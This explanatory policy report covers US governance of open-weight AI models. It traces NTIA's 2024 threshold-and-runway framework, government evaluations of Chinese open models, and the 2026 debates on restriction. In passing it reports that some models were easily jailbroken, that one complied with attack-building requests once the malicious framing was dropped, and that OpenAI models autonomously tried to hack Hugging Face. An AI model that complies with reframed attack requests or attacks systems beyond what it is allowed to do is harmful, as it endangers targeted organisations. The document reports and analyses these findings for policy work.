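To collect evidence, the government would standardise tests and audits, carry out and fund research, and decide which models needed testing before their weights became public. Where it had the legal power, it would compel audits of some closed models, especially those more capable than any open one. For each risk, it would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses.

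To evaluate the evidence, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", which is the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open ones:

runway = date an open model gains the capability − date a leading closed model gained it

If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January and an open model matched it the following January, all the testing, deliberation and rulemaking would have to fit into those 12 months.

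Commenters disagreed about the length of the gap. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI calculated that Llama 2 70B had rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight months. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate, but it mostly discussed how long customers take to put a model to use, which NTIA had not asked about. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the gap.

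If the marginal risks crossed a threshold, the government could restrict the weights or access to the model. NTIA thought other measures would often work better, such as controls on dangerous materials, stronger phishing filters, and better moderation on platforms where people share abusive images.

### How an indicator would lead to a response

In an appendix table, NTIA shows how officials might make such a decision about the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon. The two indicators in the example are how much training a person would need to build the weapon with a model's help and how hard it is to buy the materials. NTIA meant the table to illustrate the method and did not propose the thresholds in it.

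| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

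In this table, 0 means doing nothing, 1 means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model, 2 means restricting materials, and 3 means controlling how customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data.

Suppose experts test a model and find that someone with a relevant master's degree could use it to make a weapon, with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The matching cell contains "1 or 2", so officials would consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. If they regulated the materials heavily, the case would move to the bottom row, where the entry is 0, and the weights could stay public.

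If a later model could guide a hobbyist through the same work, only option 1 in the table would remain, because the materials are already heavily regulated. Controls elsewhere can thus delay a restriction on weights, but a more capable model can make one necessary again.

### Whether the evidence would arrive in time

The table has no column for time, although the answer depends on it. If the model the experts tested was already open, restricting its weights would come too late. NTIA raised this objection to its own approach, noting that evidence justifying a restriction "might arise only after" developers had released the models. In response, it treated the abilities of closed models as an early indicator of what open models could do months or years later.

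For this to work, the government needs to test the best closed models thoroughly, including without their safeguards and after fine-tuning, since users will make the same changes to an open model. NTIA hoped to rely on the new US AI Safety Institute, which planned to test leading models before and after their release. But NTIA recommended compulsory audits only where the government already had the authority to require them.

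Closed models also have to reach the dangerous ability first, which was a fair assumption for general language models in 2024 but a poor one for biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that many of the most advanced biological design tools, including Evo and RFdiffusion, were fully open. When an open model is the first to gain an ability, there is no lead time. There is also none if someone steals a closed model's weights and publishes them, which Meta had given as a reason not to rely on secrecy.

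Even where closed models lead, the government has to act before open ones catch up. Stability AI estimated that this takes eight months, which is less than the 270 days Biden allowed for the study alone. A restriction would take longer still if it needed a new law, and NTIA did not examine in detail which existing powers the government could use. This is a good reason to agree on thresholds and responses in advance, as NTIA proposed, though NTIA left other agencies to set the numbers.

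Finally, a US restriction would do little about weights that developers publish abroad. Stability AI said that Falcon-180B, from an institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, had overtaken GPT-3.5 within about ten months. NTIA recognised that restrictions would depend largely on agreement with other countries. Without such agreement, a warning from closed models could still give the United States time to regulate materials and strengthen its defences, but it would not enable the country to keep the weights out of circulation.

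## US policy on open-weight models after the order was revoked

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 executive actions he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which gave no reason specific to AI. The revocation had little effect on Section 4.6, because NTIA had published its report six months earlier and the report was not binding. It did end duties still in force, such as the requirement that companies report very large training runs, and the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Section 3(k) also lapsed.

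Actions agencies had already taken under the order stayed in effect until they were withdrawn. In Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (23 January 2025), Trump told three advisers to review all of that work. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed American "global AI dominance". NTIA's report contained no rule to rescind, and its main advice, to leave open weights unrestricted for the time being, was consistent with the new policy. In March, the White House told Congress that a 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks, which Biden's order had addressed, also remained in force.

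In January 2025, just before the handover, Biden's Commerce Department issued a binding export rule that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the exemption, quotes the department's reasoning that the benefits of publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". NTIA had not drawn that conclusion six months earlier. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

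### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 also called for a national plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as the *2025 AI Action Plan*. Its section on open models cites much the same benefits as NTIA did, for small companies, privacy and research, and adds Zuckerberg's argument that the leading open models should be American. The section describes the decision to publish a model as "fundamentally up to the developer" and does not discuss risks.

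The plan gave NTIA one task, to bring companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. NTIA, which had earlier proposed monitoring these models for danger, was now supposed to promote them. The plan assigned testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name of the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI's tasks included checking leading Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

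### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of open-weight models from at least three developers, all Chinese: DeepSeek in September 2025, and Z.ai and Moonshot AI in 2026. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models it tested were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more detailed. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June 2026. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and compared the results with those of other models, including three closed American ones. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

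| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics olympiad problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

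The open models score about the same as the closed ones in science and mathematics, but those tests can hardly show a gap because nearly every model gets close to full marks. The programming test is more informative because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, which makes it hard for developers to train for.

GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack but lacked the malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though CAISI graded those answers for detail, not accuracy.

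CAISI did not test any model with its trained refusals removed, and acknowledged that its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. This is a serious gap in the evidence because Biden had asked in his order what people could easily modify a model to do, NTIA had worried about the same thing, and anyone with the weights can run the missing test.

### How far open models trail closed ones

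Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own estimate of the lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI matched each open model with the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. NTIA had proposed the same measurement, which it called the "policymaking runway".

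| Open model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack on a company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on it than a closed model released seven months earlier, so the headline range describes the best open model, not open models in general. AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task.

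CAISI's results are close to AISI's. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of about four months, and level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used other organisations' data and gave a general gap of four to eight months.

Open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

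The gap may not keep shrinking. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI does not claim to know when open models will match them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, gives a first indication. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports joint tests by CAISI and AISI in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In tests on 41 browser flaws, the American models gained full control of the target 20 times, while K3 never did.

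### Which of NTIA's findings have dated

NTIA had called the extra cyber risk from open weights uncertain, and had cited a British forecast that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would depend on human experts in the near term. That forecast had expired by 2026. R Street's *Model Panic*, a think-tank article that opposes restrictions, describes how Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mythos is closed, but K3, an open-weight model, completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directed it to and gave it access. The simulation has no defenders, so this is still well short of the attacks on a wide range of targets in Biden's definition, though much closer than anything Llama 2 could do.

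NTIA's statement that no model helped with weapons more than the internet did is also out of date as a description of the technology. By December 2025, AISI had found that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. Neither that result nor CAISI's biology test, which ignored accuracy, establishes how much an open model would help a novice make a weapon. The government's published evidence on this question is hardly better than it was in 2024.

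Some of what NTIA wrote has held up. Closed models still lead open ones, as its warning system requires. NTIA also expected defenders to benefit from open models, and according to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI models that tried to hack into it in the summer of 2026. The attackers were closed models acting autonomously, so NTIA's description of loss of control as "as-yet speculative" now looks rather dated.

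### The move to Chinese open models

Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models, although Zuckerberg had warned in 2023 that the next leading open model would come from Abu Dhabi. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models of September 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Llama 2 70B. Few people could run it at home, but anyone can rent the hardware to run it.

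Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, attribute China's support for open weights partly to its shortage of computing power. Publishing models gives Chinese chipmakers something to design for, and it takes advantage of the United States' lack of legal tools for regulating published weights.

American companies kept releasing open-weight models. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and the start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion two months later as an American alternative to DeepSeek, according to State of AI. Meta has released both open and closed models since Llama 4, whose weights it published in April 2025. Its open Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal device, so it does not compete with K3. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*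 (2026) attributes some of the Chinese lead to irregular American releases, because developers cannot plan around a model that may have no successor.

### The government's actions in 2026

The strictest American measure of the year applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government was concerned about the models' hacking ability, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), and had lifted the controls by early July.

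Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the directive and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. Lawfare thinks the timing was deliberate. Either way, the episode gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer weights they already hold, because no government can cut off their access to them.

Also in June, the White House issued an executive order on testing models before release. The framework that followed in August reportedly exempts American open-weight models. If so, the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a developer can withdraw a faulty model after release only if the model is closed.

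Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a technique called distillation, and of using Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the government complained about fraudulent access and smuggled chips, not about the publication of the weights.

Set against NTIA's recommendations, the public record looks like this:

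| NTIA's recommendation | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standardise tests and audits | Partly done: CAISI built tests and published results |
| Support research | Partly done: the Action Plan backed shared computing for academics |
| Decide which models need testing before release | The June order addressed this, reportedly with an exemption for American open weights |
| Compel audits of some closed models | No public example |
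| Set indicators, thresholds and responses for each risk | No published set |
| Measure the lag between closed and open models | Done by CAISI and AISI |
| Restrict weights if a threshold is crossed | No restriction on open weights |

The most important gap is the lack of thresholds for government action. CAISI can report that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% at building browser attacks, but its assessment sets no score at which the government would act, so officials still have to improvise. The June directive, which the government imposed and lifted within a month, is an example of such improvisation.

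### Proposals to restrict open weights

People who want restrictions can now point to a shorter gap and to an open model that can carry out attacks. Hedlin reports that some AI safety experts expect a ban "before too long", and thinks a ban would be a big mistake. More than 25 companies rejected a ban in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026. Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face signed it, and OpenAI joined days later, according to CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Many of the signatories sell the chips, computers or hosting that open models need, which makes their agreement less surprising.

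Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued against open weights a week before the letter, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. If free models are only a few months behind, a developer has only those months to earn back the cost of training. This may be true, but someone who wants AI to slow down would count it in favour of open weights.

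Anthropic argued instead that the danger lies in authoritarian governments having powerful models at all. The worst case might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army, which no rule about publication would affect. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) objects that domestic penalties would favour closed systems in the US and leave open ones to other countries.

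*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness between a ban and free release, based on a risk assessment of each model. Deciding which tier a model belongs in is difficult. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes of similar plans in Beijing that, without reliable tests, some judgments may be wrong, and an open model that passes by mistake spreads worldwide. In November 2026, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

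Khawam thinks export controls can reduce the risks, but only if they are applied at the right points. The K3 affair suggests two such points, both before a model is published: the chips a foreign developer trains on, and its access to American models whose outputs it could copy. Controls there might lengthen the lag, but they would not affect K3, which is already out.

### Proposals to support open models

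American laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. This would address the irregular releases, but nobody has set a standard for passing the evaluation.

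Hedlin would rather have the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Agencies that need models they can customise and host themselves would favour American open ones, building on the Energy Department's existing Genesis Open Models Initiative. Closed laboratories could also sell the right to distil their models. Hedlin also argues that China is more likely to accept joint safety standards for open models if the United States has leading open models that would have to meet them too.

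The plan depends on safeguards that keep working after other people have the model. AISI writes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk. Hedlin thinks the United States is well placed to develop better ways to remove dangerous abilities from a model and to add safeguards that people cannot easily remove. With payment on delivery, the public would at least not pay for models whose safeguards fail the test, provided the test includes attempts to undo them.

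### Whether weights are speech

Any US licensing scheme for weights would probably be challenged in court, because some commenters had already told NTIA that the First Amendment protects publishing them. Rozenshtein (2024) argued the opposite in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, soon after the comment period closed. He reasoned that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

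A rival argument in Lawfare is that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they model expression and are made out of it. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the weights, since nobody reads them, but it is not a safe basis for a statute. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and advises lawmakers to build speech protections into any licensing regime regardless. Courts generally expect a body that licenses speech to apply definite standards and decide quickly. A definition as loose as the one in Section 3(k) would probably not be definite enough.

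### Beijing's draft export controls

While Americans debated restrictions, China began preparing its own. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging tiered policy under which developers could publish basic models freely, advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese models would not remain free to download.

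Beijing published draft export controls later that month. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, treats them as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights, and a problem for the foreign governments and companies that had relied on Chinese models for their independence. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft more calmly, as notice that Beijing can stop the flow of models but not as a sign that it is doing so now. In either case, weights already downloaded would stay in use. The next generation might not be available, and developers who had planned on it would then have to choose between older Chinese models and whatever American companies publish.
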